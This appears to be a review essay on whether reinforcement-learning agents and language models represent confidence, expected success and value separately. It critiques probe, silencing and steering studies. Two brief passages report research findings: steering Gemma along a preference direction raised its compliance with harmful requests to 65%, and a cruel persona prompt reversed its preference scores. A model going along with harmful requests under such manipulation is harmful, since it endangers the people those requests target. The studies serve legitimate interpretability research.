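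In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained agents to watch moving dots and reach toward a target with a simulated arm. The actor and critic shared most of the network, including 128 recurrent units. Agents earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a small bonus for moving the arm forward.

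Wispinski and colleagues recorded the critic's prediction just before the arm touched a target and compared it with the confidence ratings of 13 people who had done a similar task. Both the prediction and the ratings rose with the strength of the motion. The researchers therefore treat the critic's prediction as a stand-in for confidence.

The comparison works because the expected reward was almost equal to the chance of being right when the prediction was measured. This was just before the arm reached the target, so there was almost no delay left to reduce the value of the reward, and the bonus was at most 0.0015 per step. If the reward for a correct answer varied, the critic's prediction would vary with it even when the agent's confidence stayed the same.

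Value and confidence can also differ when the reward for a correct answer is fixed. Suppose the sure reward in Webb and colleagues' task is 0.75. An agent that always takes the better option should expect 0.75 whether its chance of answering correctly is 0.55 or 0.70, because it would take the sure reward in both cases. If its chance were 0.90, it would answer and expect 0.90. The critic's prediction would therefore be the same for all confidence levels below 0.75, even if other parts of the network represented the differences between them.

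Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar internal signals either. Wispinski and colleagues trained other agents to respond with simulated eye movements and replaced the recurrent units in some of them with non-recurrent ones. The agents without recurrent units had patterns of accuracy and response time similar to those of the recurrent agents, but their activity suggested that they waited for a single strong moment of motion instead of accumulating evidence over time, as the recurrent agents did.

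### Varying probability and reward magnitude together

Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained networks on offers that varied in both probability and reward magnitude. Each network had 256 recurrent units, with an actor and a critic that read from the same units. The researchers trained 20 networks on five tasks using PPO. In one task, each offer had separate inputs for its quantity and its probability. The two goods also differed in how much each unit was worth, which the networks had to learn from reward. The value of an offer was

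value = worth per unit × quantity × probability.

All 20 networks learned to choose the more valuable offer on over 90% of completed trials. To find out where the networks calculated value, Battista and colleagues removed the connections between the recurrent units and examined the activity produced by the inputs alone. The networks could no longer choose, but their activity still contained information about value. The product of quantity and probability explained the main directions of this activity better than their sum did. For each offer, the weights from the quantity and probability inputs were also strongly correlated across units.

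This is good evidence that the networks began combining probability and magnitude at the input. In the intact networks, the main direction of activity varied with the value of the chosen offer, and the next direction varied with the choice.

Battista and colleagues also argue that the networks must have learned to multiply probability by quantity, because they could evaluate new combinations of the two. They trained ten networks on trials where either the probabilities were fixed at 0.5 or the quantities were fixed at half their maximum. The networks then chose accurately when both varied. The researchers say a simple additive strategy would fail this test.

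But adding the probability to the quantity, expressed as a share of its maximum, would give the right choice on every training trial and on most new offers. Suppose probability and quantity can each be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and we leave out offers worth less than a tenth of the maximum, as Battista and colleagues did. The remaining offers form 220 pairs in which one is worth more than the other. The additive rule picks the better offer in 196 pairs, ties in 20 and picks the worse one in 4. With random guesses on ties, it would be right about 94% of the time. The analysis of activity is therefore stronger evidence for multiplication than accurate choices on new offers are.

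The experiment doesn't show whether the networks also kept probability separate from value. The main analyses tested for units that followed the values of the offers, the value of the chosen offer or the choice, but not for a signal that followed probability alone. In contrast, *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry* related the activity of individual neurons in monkeys to probability and magnitude separately.

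That analysis would be more informative in another of Battista and colleagues' tasks, in which the first offer disappears before the second appears. It would reveal little while an offer was present, because the network's inputs would contain both the probability and the amount. If the network stored only the first offer's value during the delay, its activity would be the same for a 0.9 chance of 2 units as for a 0.3 chance of 6 units of the same good. If a probe could distinguish these offers during the delay, the network must have stored more than their value.

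Because the experimenter supplied the probability, even this test would not show how the network represents its own chance of answering correctly. None of these experiments required a network to judge its chance of success from uncertain evidence while a separate cue varied the size of the reward.

Another approach is distributional reinforcement learning, which trains the critic to predict the probability of each possible amount of reward, not just the average. An ordinary critic would predict 9 points for both a 90% chance of 10 points and a 30% chance of 30. A distributional critic would predict a different distribution for each, so its output would distinguish probability from magnitude, but only because the designer had trained it to do so. Under a pass/fail reward, the chance of success would again determine the whole prediction.

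### Designed and learned separation

A separate critic reflects the designer's choice of architecture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an actor and a critic can have separate networks or share most of one. In either case, the critic normally estimates value, and the actor may also need an estimate of confidence. The basic motion task only requires the actor to choose the more likely direction, while the sure-bet task also requires it to determine whether that choice is likely enough to be right.

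The design can also determine whether silencing value signals affects behaviour. In Song and colleagues' model, the value network has no connections back to the decision network, so removing the value network can't affect a trained model's choices. Battista and colleagues used shared units, and silencing excitatory units that followed the chosen value reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing those that followed the choice. The claim that networks need value signals to learn a task but not to perform it is therefore true of Song and colleagues' design, but not of reward-trained networks in general.

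Garcin and colleagues define an optimal representation as one that keeps everything needed for a task in the most compact form possible. They argue that a shared representation usually can't be optimal for both acting and predicting reward, because the two tasks need different information. This is a reason to expect that training might lead an actor and a critic to develop different representations, but the difference need not correspond to the one between confidence and value.

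Training a network only to predict value can also give its activity information about probability. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* describes recurrent networks that learned to predict reward when they could observe only part of their environment. The networks' activity came to resemble beliefs, meaning the probabilities of each state the environment might be in. Weighted sums of the activity could approximate these beliefs, and the researchers could decode the actual state from the activity.

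However, untrained networks with random connections also passed both tests. The trained networks differed from them only in how their activity changed over time. A probe that finds confidence in a small network may therefore be reading information that the network's connections preserve by chance, so the result needs a comparison with an untrained network of the same design.

A modified sure-bet task could better test whether networks learn to represent confidence and value separately. Suppose a cue sets the prize for a correct answer at 1 or 2 points, and the sure reward is always 70% of the prize. The table shows the best action and its value at two levels of confidence.

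| Confidence | Prize | Sure reward | Best action | Value of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | Take the sure reward | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | Answer | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.4 | Take the sure reward | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.4 | Answer | 1.8 |

The actor could choose perfectly using confidence alone, but the critic would need to take the prize into account. If a network with both outputs represented confidence and value separately, that might be only because its designer gave it those two outputs.

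The experimenter could instead train the network without a critic by subtracting a constant from every reward. Song and colleagues say that the network can still learn this way, but more slowly and less reliably. If a value signal appeared in such a network, training would not have directly required it, as in a language model trained with GRPO. The experimenter could then silence the signal and see whether the network's bets changed.

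## Probes for expected success in language models

Researchers can predict a language model's reward from its activations, sometimes before the model begins to answer, even when training uses no critic. They usually score each answer as right or wrong, so they are predicting expected success. It is harder to tell whether the activations contain more information about success than the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which researchers can calculate from its output.

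Researchers often judge a forecast by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher number to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, so a forecast of 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one would score 1, despite being badly overconfident about the wrong ones.

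### A few units that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou looked for individual units that encode a model's forecast of success. They mainly studied versions of Qwen 2.5 that had learned to solve maths problems through pass/fail reward. Their probe is a small network with 1,024 hidden units. After each token, it takes the activations in one layer of the language model as input and outputs a predicted reward.

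The probe learns from prediction errors, as a critic does. Let V(t) be its output after token t, and let r be the final reward. The errors are

γV(t) − V(t − 1) during the answer, and r − V(T) after the last token, T.

Training minimizes the sum of the squared errors. If the probe outputs 0.4 after one token and 0.7 after the next, the error is about 0.3, and training pulls the two predictions together. Information about the outcome therefore spreads back from the end of the answer to the beginning. The discount, γ, is 0.99999, which lowers a prediction made 1,000 tokens before the end by only 1%. The output is therefore very nearly an estimate of the probability of success.

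Xu and colleagues then tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They ranked the language model's units by the total size of each one's weights into the probe, and removed the lowest-ranked units from the probe's input. The probe ranked questions about as well with under 1% of the units as with all of them. They call the remaining units "value neurons", and also found them in Llama and Phi models and on tasks such as coding and following instructions. The units found on different datasets overlapped much more than expected by chance.

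This shows that a few units are enough, but not that the other units lack the information. Xu and colleagues point out that under pass/fail reward, a single number, the probability of success, summarises everything the activations can reveal about the outcome. If a hundred units all responded to the difficulty of the question, a probe might do well with any ten of them. A probe with 1,024 hidden units might also do some of the calculation itself.

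Forecasts made before the answer were only modestly accurate. Across four models and two datasets, the value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe of all the units and 0.52 for the models' verbal confidence. Question length alone scored 0.62 and beat the value neurons on both datasets in the smallest model. The comparison gave the value neurons an advantage, because the researchers reported their score at whichever level of pruning worked best. Forecasts made at the end of the answer were better, with an AUROC mostly above 0.8.

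The probability of the answer's first token scored only 0.48, but the first word of a worked solution, such as "To" or "Let", has little to do with whether the final answer will be right. The low score therefore doesn't show that the units encode anything beyond answer probability. A fair comparison would use the probability of the final answer.

The paper describes the same units as both value neurons and predictors of confidence. Under pass/fail reward, the experiments give no reason to prefer either name.

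### Units that follow changes in expected success

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to find units that respond when a solution improves or goes wrong. They trained it to predict the change in the model's success rate from one paragraph to the next, using only paragraphs that changed the rate by more than 0.3. Again, a small share of the units was enough, which they call "dopamine neurons". The activity of one of them peaked when a solution reached a key step and dipped when the solution went wrong. But the probe's overall accuracy was low. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its output had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the actual changes.

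Matching these targets also doesn't show that a unit encodes a prediction error, despite the name. A prediction error depends on what the network expected, but the targets depend only on the model's actual success rates before and after a paragraph. A unit that only responded to whether a step was good or bad would match them just as well.

The probe was still useful for choosing between solutions. At each paragraph break, the researchers had a model write four continuations and kept the one with the highest probe score. This gave an average accuracy of 72.3% across three models on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 66.1% when they picked a continuation at random.

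Demircan, Saanum and colleagues studied Llama 3 70B as it learned simple reinforcement-learning tasks from examples in its prompt. They found patterns in its activations that closely matched prediction errors.

### Silencing the units

Xu and colleagues also silenced the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time and measured the model's accuracy on MATH500. They compared this with silencing random units and with silencing units chosen by Wanda, a pruning method based on the sizes of weights and activations. Without silencing, the model solved 75.2% of the problems.

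| Layer | Value neurons silenced | Random units silenced | Wanda units silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

The researchers also trained a similar probe to predict the next token and silenced the units it relied on most. Accuracy hardly changed, so removing units that are informative to a probe does not by itself explain the damage from silencing value neurons.

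Xu and colleagues tested factual recall after silencing value neurons in layer 2. Accuracy changed little on two sets of factual questions, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 93.0% to 52.8%. They suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

The length of the answers could also explain the difference. A maths solution may take hundreds of tokens, while a name or date takes only a few. If silencing corrupted one token in a thousand, a 500-token solution would be unaffected 61% of the time and a ten-token answer 99% of the time. Factual questions with such short answers are therefore not a close control for maths problems.

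It is also unclear why a model would need to forecast its own success to do arithmetic. When Stolyarova and colleagues silenced the anterior cingulate cortex in rats, how long the rats waited stopped reflecting the evidence, but their accuracy didn't fall. A comparable result in a language model would be worse confidence ratings with answers about as good as before. The model's accuracy of 1.2% with the units silenced suggests that those units also carry something it needs to write a solution at all.

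Some of these units may have very large activations. In many language models, a few units are far more active than the rest on almost any input, and silencing them can disrupt the model whatever they represent. Xu and colleagues tested four methods of selecting such unusual units or weights in layer 2. Accuracy on MATH500 stayed between 65.8% and 76.0%, compared with 37.0% when value neurons were silenced, so large activations alone are unlikely to explain the result in that layer. But the paper reports these extra controls only for layer 2, and the largest drops were in layers 3 and 5. In layer 3, silencing other important units, selected with Wanda, also did considerable damage.

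The researchers still say that overlap with large activations could confound the results, and they leave open whether probes trained on different sets of answers would pick the same units. They describe the silencing results as preliminary, although they call them "causal evidence" in the abstract. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but don't report its results.

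### What the answer probability represents

When a model answers with a single word or letter, its answer probability is easy to measure. The model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and the gap between two logits determines the tokens' relative probabilities. If there are only two answers, a gap of 0 makes them equally likely, and a gap of 2 gives the favoured answer a probability of 88%. The gap might reflect the strength of the evidence, or partly reflect something irrelevant, such as a general tendency to output "above" instead of "below".

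Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested this using a statistical model of confidence that neuroscientists apply to animals. They asked language models that can process images to judge which of two noisy patches had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was angular or round. A language model gives identical logits for identical images, so the researchers varied irrelevant details, such as the noise in the patches or the exact position of the circles, to replace the noise in an animal's senses.

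The researchers checked that the models' choices followed the evidence and that the logit gap grew steadily as the evidence for one answer increased. They then tested whether a larger gap meant the answer was more likely to be correct for evidence of the same strength, and whether the gaps formed a folded X, rising with the evidence on correct trials and falling on errors. The table shows the slopes for Qwen 2.5 7B, including those from a task where it judged which of two cities had more people. The evidence has a different scale in each task, so only the signs of the slopes are comparable between rows.

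| Task | Slope of the gap when correct | Slope of the gap when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Circle size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| City population | +0.304 | −0.145 |

The city task is useful because the model has to recall the evidence instead of seeing it. Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, but the gap still predicted which answers were correct among pairs with similar population ratios. Two versions of Google's Gemma and a reasoning model, Gemini Flash 3, mostly showed the same patterns. The main exception was Gemma 3 on the contrast task, where the gap stayed flat on errors. The researchers left out Gemma 4's results on circle size because its accuracy was close to chance.

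The full pattern did not appear in more complex visual reasoning. Qwen and Gemini answered questions about computer-generated scenes, such as whether two groups contained the same number of objects, while the researchers varied how blurred the images were. Answers with a larger gap were still more likely to be correct. For Qwen's counting questions, predicting correctness from both the gap and the amount of blur, rather than from blur alone, raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.73. But as the images became clearer, the gap on errors stayed about the same or grew instead of shrinking.

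Kumaran and colleagues argue that this result is not clear evidence against the gap as a measure of confidence. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so nobody knows exactly what pattern a good confidence signal should have. Another possible explanation is that the models detected how blurred an image was, in which case their confidence in errors should be higher when the evidence is stronger, as in the calculation for mice.

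Even where all the patterns appear, the gap may measure raw evidence rather than the probability of being correct. That probability rises with the strength of the evidence, so both would produce a folded X. To distinguish them, an experimenter would need to vary how reliable the evidence is without changing its strength. Among answers with equal gaps, those based on less reliable evidence should be less accurate if the gap represents raw evidence, but equally accurate if it represents a probability.

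The researchers also tested whether the gap predicted Qwen's behaviour. They showed the model its earlier answer to a contrast question and told it to give the user that answer if it had at least a 60% chance of being correct, and otherwise to abstain. Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials. Of the answers it gave, 99.95% were correct, compared with 92.2% of all its original answers. The size of the gap predicted abstention better than the difference in contrast did, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.80.

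Qwen withheld too many answers, although Kumaran and colleagues call this behaviour near-optimal. Their description fits only its choice of which answers to withhold. Of the withheld answers, 91.2% were correct, so at most 22% could have had a chance of 60% or less of being right, even if all the others were certain to be right. Qwen should therefore have given most of them to the user. The researchers also report that Qwen's decisions matched a simple cutoff on the gap in 91.6% of trials, but two unrelated rules that each withheld 87.7% of the answers would agree 78% of the time.

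### Confidence stored after the answer

A model's verbal confidence could just reflect the probability it assigned to its answer. It could also come from a separate assessment, made either when someone asks for the model's confidence or as soon as the answer is complete. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compared these possibilities, mainly using Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions.

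The prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a colon, after which the model gave its rating. A language model's activations at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so activations at the line break can't depend on the rating instructions. The model must therefore compute any confidence signal found there without being asked to rate its confidence.

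The researchers first steered the model using directions for high and low confidence. Adding these directions at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding them at the final colon worked best in later layers (30 to 35). Steering the token just after the line break had no effect.

They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from another question. If the model was confident about the original question but not about the other one, the swap lowered its rating, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence did not shift the ratings in this way. These results are better evidence than a probe alone could provide because they show that changing the activations changes the rating.

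Another experiment traced how the signal reached the final colon. With a short prompt, blocking the direct flow of information from the line break to the colon changed the rating on up to about 21% of trials. Blocking it from the question and answer changed only about 10%, the same as blocking it from an irrelevant token. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored assessment instead of making a new one. It must also have other routes, since most ratings did not change. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the flow from the line break had no effect, perhaps because the signal could pass through some of the many tokens in between.

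The stored signal contains more than the answer's probability. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in verbal confidence, while activations at the line break in one of the later layers explained 38%. Steering activations at the last token before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first word, had no effect on the confidence rating. Gemma seems to assess its answer after producing it, unlike the small networks that Webb and colleagues studied, in which one variable could provide both the choice and the confidence.

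Despite this extra information, verbal confidence predicted correctness less well than the average probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the extra information may therefore reflect how the model tends to use the rating scale, or how familiar a topic seems, rather than the model's chance of being right.

Kumaran and colleagues found similar results with numerical ratings, with maths and general-knowledge questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, confidence was also spread across the written reasoning. Disrupting the activations only at the line break no longer changed the rating, but swapping them did.

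### Forecasts before and after answering

Writing an answer can give a model more information about its chance of success. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) measured this gain in five open models by training one linear probe on activations from before the answer and another on activations from after it. A third probe was trained to predict the second probe's output from the activations before the answer. The table shows the average AUROC for each probe.

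| Type of question | Before answering | Before answering, trained to predict the later probe | After answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The third probe can use only information available before the answer. It may do better than the first because its targets are less noisy. For similar questions that a model gets right 70% of the time, the first probe is trained on labels of 1 or 0, while the third is trained on the later probe's outputs, which may be close to 0.7.

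The best probes also outperformed verbal confidence, by 0.05 to 0.15 in AUROC depending on the type of question and when the model gave its rating. Kale did not compare the probes with answer probability, so they may not provide any information beyond it. The activations came from the end of prompts that asked the model for its confidence, so unlike the signal at the line break, they can't show that a model makes a forecast without being asked.

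### Training a model on its own forecast

GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers as its baseline. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) replaced this average with a linear probe's prediction from the model's own activations. They call the prediction "value", but because the reward was pass/fail, it is again an estimate of expected success.

The probe uses activations from the end of the question and the end of the model's reasoning, along with measures of the model's uncertainty about each token. Access to the reasoning makes the probe's predictions more accurate, but if it predicted 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, every prediction error would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

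To avoid this, Choi and colleagues had the model write two answers to each question and used the activations from each answer to set the baseline for the other. This method raised Qwen3-4B's average score on a set of maths benchmarks from 25.8% to 50.1%. The score reached only 40.7% when each answer's baseline was set from its own activations, and 49.3% with PPO using a separate critic as large as the model.

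The researchers also trained the model on six types of task, including coding, science and logic. It averaged 58.1% across 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for a strong variant of GRPO. The probe was trained alongside the model, and the accuracy of its forecasts stayed about the same throughout training.

These results show that a probe can predict expected success well enough to replace a critic. Because the training program uses this forecast outside the network, the results don't show that the network itself uses it to answer questions. The probe also receives measures of token uncertainty directly, so its success doesn't clearly show that the activations contain more than answer probability.

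### When every correct answer earns the same

Qwen may have withheld so many good answers because it underestimated its chance of being right, or because it weighted mistakes very heavily. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, the 60% threshold in the prompt corresponds to a loss of 1.5 points for a mistake, while a 99% threshold corresponds to a loss of 99 points. The prompt also included a statement that abstaining would disappoint the user, which adds a penalty for abstaining. The experiment didn't vary either penalty, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

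Choi and colleagues leave open whether their method would work with graded rewards, such as marks for an essay. An essay with an expected mark of 0.6 could be certain to get 0.6, or it could have a 60% chance of full marks and a 40% chance of zero. The best baseline for training is close to 0.6 in both cases, so a probe that predicted this baseline well would measure value but might give no information about the chance of full marks.

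A related question is whether a model has a common scale for comparing different kinds of outcomes. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of the evidence that language models have internal states that function like good or bad feelings, treats it as open whether any of the proposed states provides such a scale. Tests in which every success counts equally can't show whether one does.

Researchers could test whether Xu and colleagues' units represent only expected success by randomly assigning questions a prize of 1 or 3 points. They could then apply the probe trained on the pass/fail tasks and see whether its output changed with the prize. This would be more informative than training a new probe to predict the points, which would not be enough because the new probe could itself multiply a stored probability by a stored prize. The researchers would also have to check whether the model solved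 more of the 3-point questions, perhaps by writing longer solutions, since that should raise expected success too. If the probe's output rose with the prize while accuracy stayed the same, the units would not be representing expected success alone.

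## Probes for reward, utility and preference in language models

Marking answers as right or wrong shows how often a model succeeds, but not how strongly it favours one outcome over another. Researchers measure the strength of these preferences by fitting scores, usually called utilities, to the model's choices between pairs of options. A probe can then learn to predict the scores from activations. A high score may reflect expected success rather than how much the model values the outcome, so these studies need to control for the probability of success, but few do.

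### Fitting scores to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each question with the options in both orders. They then modelled the score of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

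Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the same function as in the formula for the mice's confidence. If two outcomes have means of 0.7 and 0.5, and σ is 0.1 for both, the model picks the first 92% of the time. If σ is 1 for the second outcome, the model picks the first only 58% of the time.

A larger variance pulls choices toward an even split, so the variance measures how inconsistently the model chooses when an outcome is on offer, not how likely the outcome is. A parrot the model is sure to get can have a high variance if the model's choice depends on the order of the options, and a coin toss for $100 can have a low variance if the model always ranks it above $40 and below $50. The variance is closer to value confidence, although a model may also choose inconsistently for reasons unrelated to how precisely it estimates an outcome's worth.

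Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes on a model's activations to predict the mean and variance for each outcome. In the larger models, these predictions accounted for choices almost as well as scores fitted directly to the choices. The activations therefore contain information about what a model will choose. But the outcomes in this part of the study were not gambles, so the mean and variance probes cannot be treated as probes for value and expected success, respectively.

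### How probability enters a preference score

The researchers also asked models to choose between lotteries. If a model's choices follow expected utility theory, then

score of lottery = p × score of winning + (1 − p) × score of losing.

The more capable the model, the closer its scores came to this formula. The same was true of "implicit lotteries", in which the model has to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, the score for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the scores for individual candidates, weighted by probability.

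This is evidence about choices, and it can look stronger than it is when outcomes have similar scores. If every candidate scored between 0.6 and 0.7, any set of odds would give an average in that range. A score of 0.65 for the election result would then be within 0.05 of the prediction even if the model had no information about who was likely to win.

Another experiment by Mazeika and colleagues shows how a preference score can amount to a probability of success. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two final outcomes. For example, one situation might lead to the good outcome 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the good outcome scores 1 and the bad one 0, an agent that cares only about outcomes should score the situations 0.7 and 0.2, the same as their probabilities of success. More capable models came closer to this pattern,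 but it disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. A probe trained on these scores would measure expected success as much as preference.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's preference score for a quantity of something often rises with the logarithm of the quantity, so going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much as going from 10 to 20. If points work the same way, a 0.9 chance of 1 point and a 0.3 chance of 3 points may have different preference scores even though their expected points are equal. A signal that differs between them might then reflect how much the model values each option rather than a separate estimate of probability. Experimenters can avoid this problem by comparing options that the model chooses equally often.

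Asking a model to rate outcomes is an unreliable substitute for observing its choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, models rated how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When each amount appeared in a separate prompt, the ratings depended only weakly on the amount. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of up to £2 at about 38 on average and gains of £6 or more at about 50. When two other models rated all the amounts in a single prompt, their ratings were almost proportional to the money. A probe trained on the separate-prompt ratings would mostly distinguish gains from losses, while one trained on the single-prompt ratings would come close to reading reward magnitude. The ratings also did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the amounts of money did.

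### A probe for preferred tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied the same scoring method to tasks. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, coding, fiction and harmful requests. They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's preference score from activations at the end of the prompt. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics missing from the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

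A probe could do well just by recognising what a task is about, for example by giving low scores to anything harmful. To check for this, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that converts text into numbers reflecting its content. The probes on Gemma and Qwen were more accurate than this baseline, especially on new topics.

The baseline controls for the content of the task but not for expected success, because a text encoder has no information about which maths problems Gemma in particular can solve. If the probe on Gemma's activations were decoding Gemma's estimate of its own chance of success, that alone could let it beat the text encoder.

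Gilg and colleagues then tested whether the probe's output changed when the model's preferences did. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and inserted a response that carried out each request. They read the probe at the end of the response, with no persona and after a prompt telling the model to play a character who enjoys cruelty. The table shows the average score for the harmful version minus that for the harmless one.

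| Probe | No persona | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

In Gemma, the evil persona reversed the sign after the response, so the probe gave harmful tasks the higher score. The text encoder received the same conversation and still gave them the lower score. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both points in Qwen, the difference in probe scores shrank toward zero without changing sign. The text encoder is also not a purely neutral baseline, because its scores for true and false statements reversed when a prompt told the model to lie.

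Steering gave the clearest effect. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for the first task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the second. As steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the share of trials on which Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The same methods did not produce a comparable effect in Qwen. The researchers also found that several perpendicular directions could predict the scores, so they don't claim that Gemma has a single direction for preference.

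### Liking or expected success

Gilg and colleagues interpret the direction as an "evaluative representation", meaning that it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Many of their results would also fit a direction that represents expected success. With no persona, Gemma's favourite tasks included comic and other creative writing, which is hard to get wrong. Its least favourite tasks were harmful requests, which developers train chat models to refuse. The probe also scored true statements higher than false ones, as it would if the direction represented being right.

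The reversals are also consistent with the probe tracking expected success. When a prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the probe scored false statements higher than true ones. A signal for truth should not reverse this way, but a signal for success in the current role might, because a liar succeeds by lying and a cruel character succeeds by causing harm. The evil persona's reversal appeared only after a response in the model's own turn, and Jiang and colleagues' signal for expected success also depended on whose turn it was.

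Steering doesn't distinguish liking a task from expecting to succeed at it, because an increase in either should make a model choose the task more often. The same ambiguity applies to the finding that strong positive steering raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

Other tests suggest that the probe tracks liking. The researchers told the models that they loved or hated a subject such as cheese, then offered them tasks in which the subject was incidental, such as a maths problem about cheese. Hating cheese has no obvious effect on the chance of solving the problem, but the change in the probe's score still correlated at 0.86 with the change in the models' choices. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, for example to say that the character found talks about AI dull instead of fascinating. When they compared the two versions,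 the probe on Gemma ranked the relevant task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases.

A persona called the "slacker" provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its prompt tells the model to prefer whatever it can finish fastest with the least thought, so its preference scores should reflect how easy tasks are. Of the probes trained on seven personas, the slacker's was the worst at predicting the other personas' preferences. It should have predicted them well if those preferences mainly reflected expected success. But a task can be quick and still have a high chance of failure, so ease is only a rough substitute for expected success.

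The probe therefore seems to track something besides expected success, but it may track expected success too. To test this, researchers could measure how often Gemma solves each maths problem in the task pool, then compare problems with the same preference score but different success rates. If the probe's output still rose with the success rate, the probe would be partly tracking expected success.

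### Prediction errors in learning from a prompt

Language models can learn which actions earn rewards from a record of earlier attempts in the prompt, without changing their weights. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied this ability in Llama 3 70B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers looked for features that tracked the prediction errors of a standard reinforcement-learning model.

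In the first task, Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose again and received points. It played 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven, and often found the best route. A learning model that accounted for future rewards explained its choices better than one that used only the next reward. The feature that best matched that model's prediction errors, in layer 34 of 80, correlated with them at 0.58. Because these errors depend on what the learner expected at the time, this match is better evidence for a prediction error than the match for the "dopamine neurons" in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*.

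Silencing this single feature made Llama earn fewer points and behave less like the learning model. Reversing and amplifying it also made later activations match values and prediction errors less closely. As a control, the researchers silenced the same layer's feature least correlated with prediction errors, which did not make Llama's choices less like the learning model's. This control is fairly easy to pass, since a feature with almost no correlation may hardly have been active during the task.

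In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a program learning to cross a 5 × 5 grid. Its predictions were better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones, so it was not just copying sequences of moves. Silencing four features that tracked prediction errors made its predictions worse, while silencing control features made little difference.

Neither task can separate value from expected success, because each action always had the same result. Llama could be uncertain about an action only because it had little experience of it. If a feature signalled that an outcome was worse than expected, the experiment could not show whether Llama had overestimated the chance of a reward or the size of the reward.

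The third task is more relevant, although it had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of words generated by a random walk through a network of linked words and had to predict the next one. Its features matched the successor representation, which records how often each state is likely to come up in the future, with later visits counting for less. If M(s, s′) is the discounted number of visits to state s′ expected from state s, and r(s′) is the reward there, then

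value of s = the sum over all states s′ of M(s, s′) × r(s′).

This formula separates what is likely to happen from how good it would be. If state s leads to only one rewarded state, with probability 0.9 and a reward of 10, then M is 0.9, r is 10 and the value is 9 (ignoring the discount).

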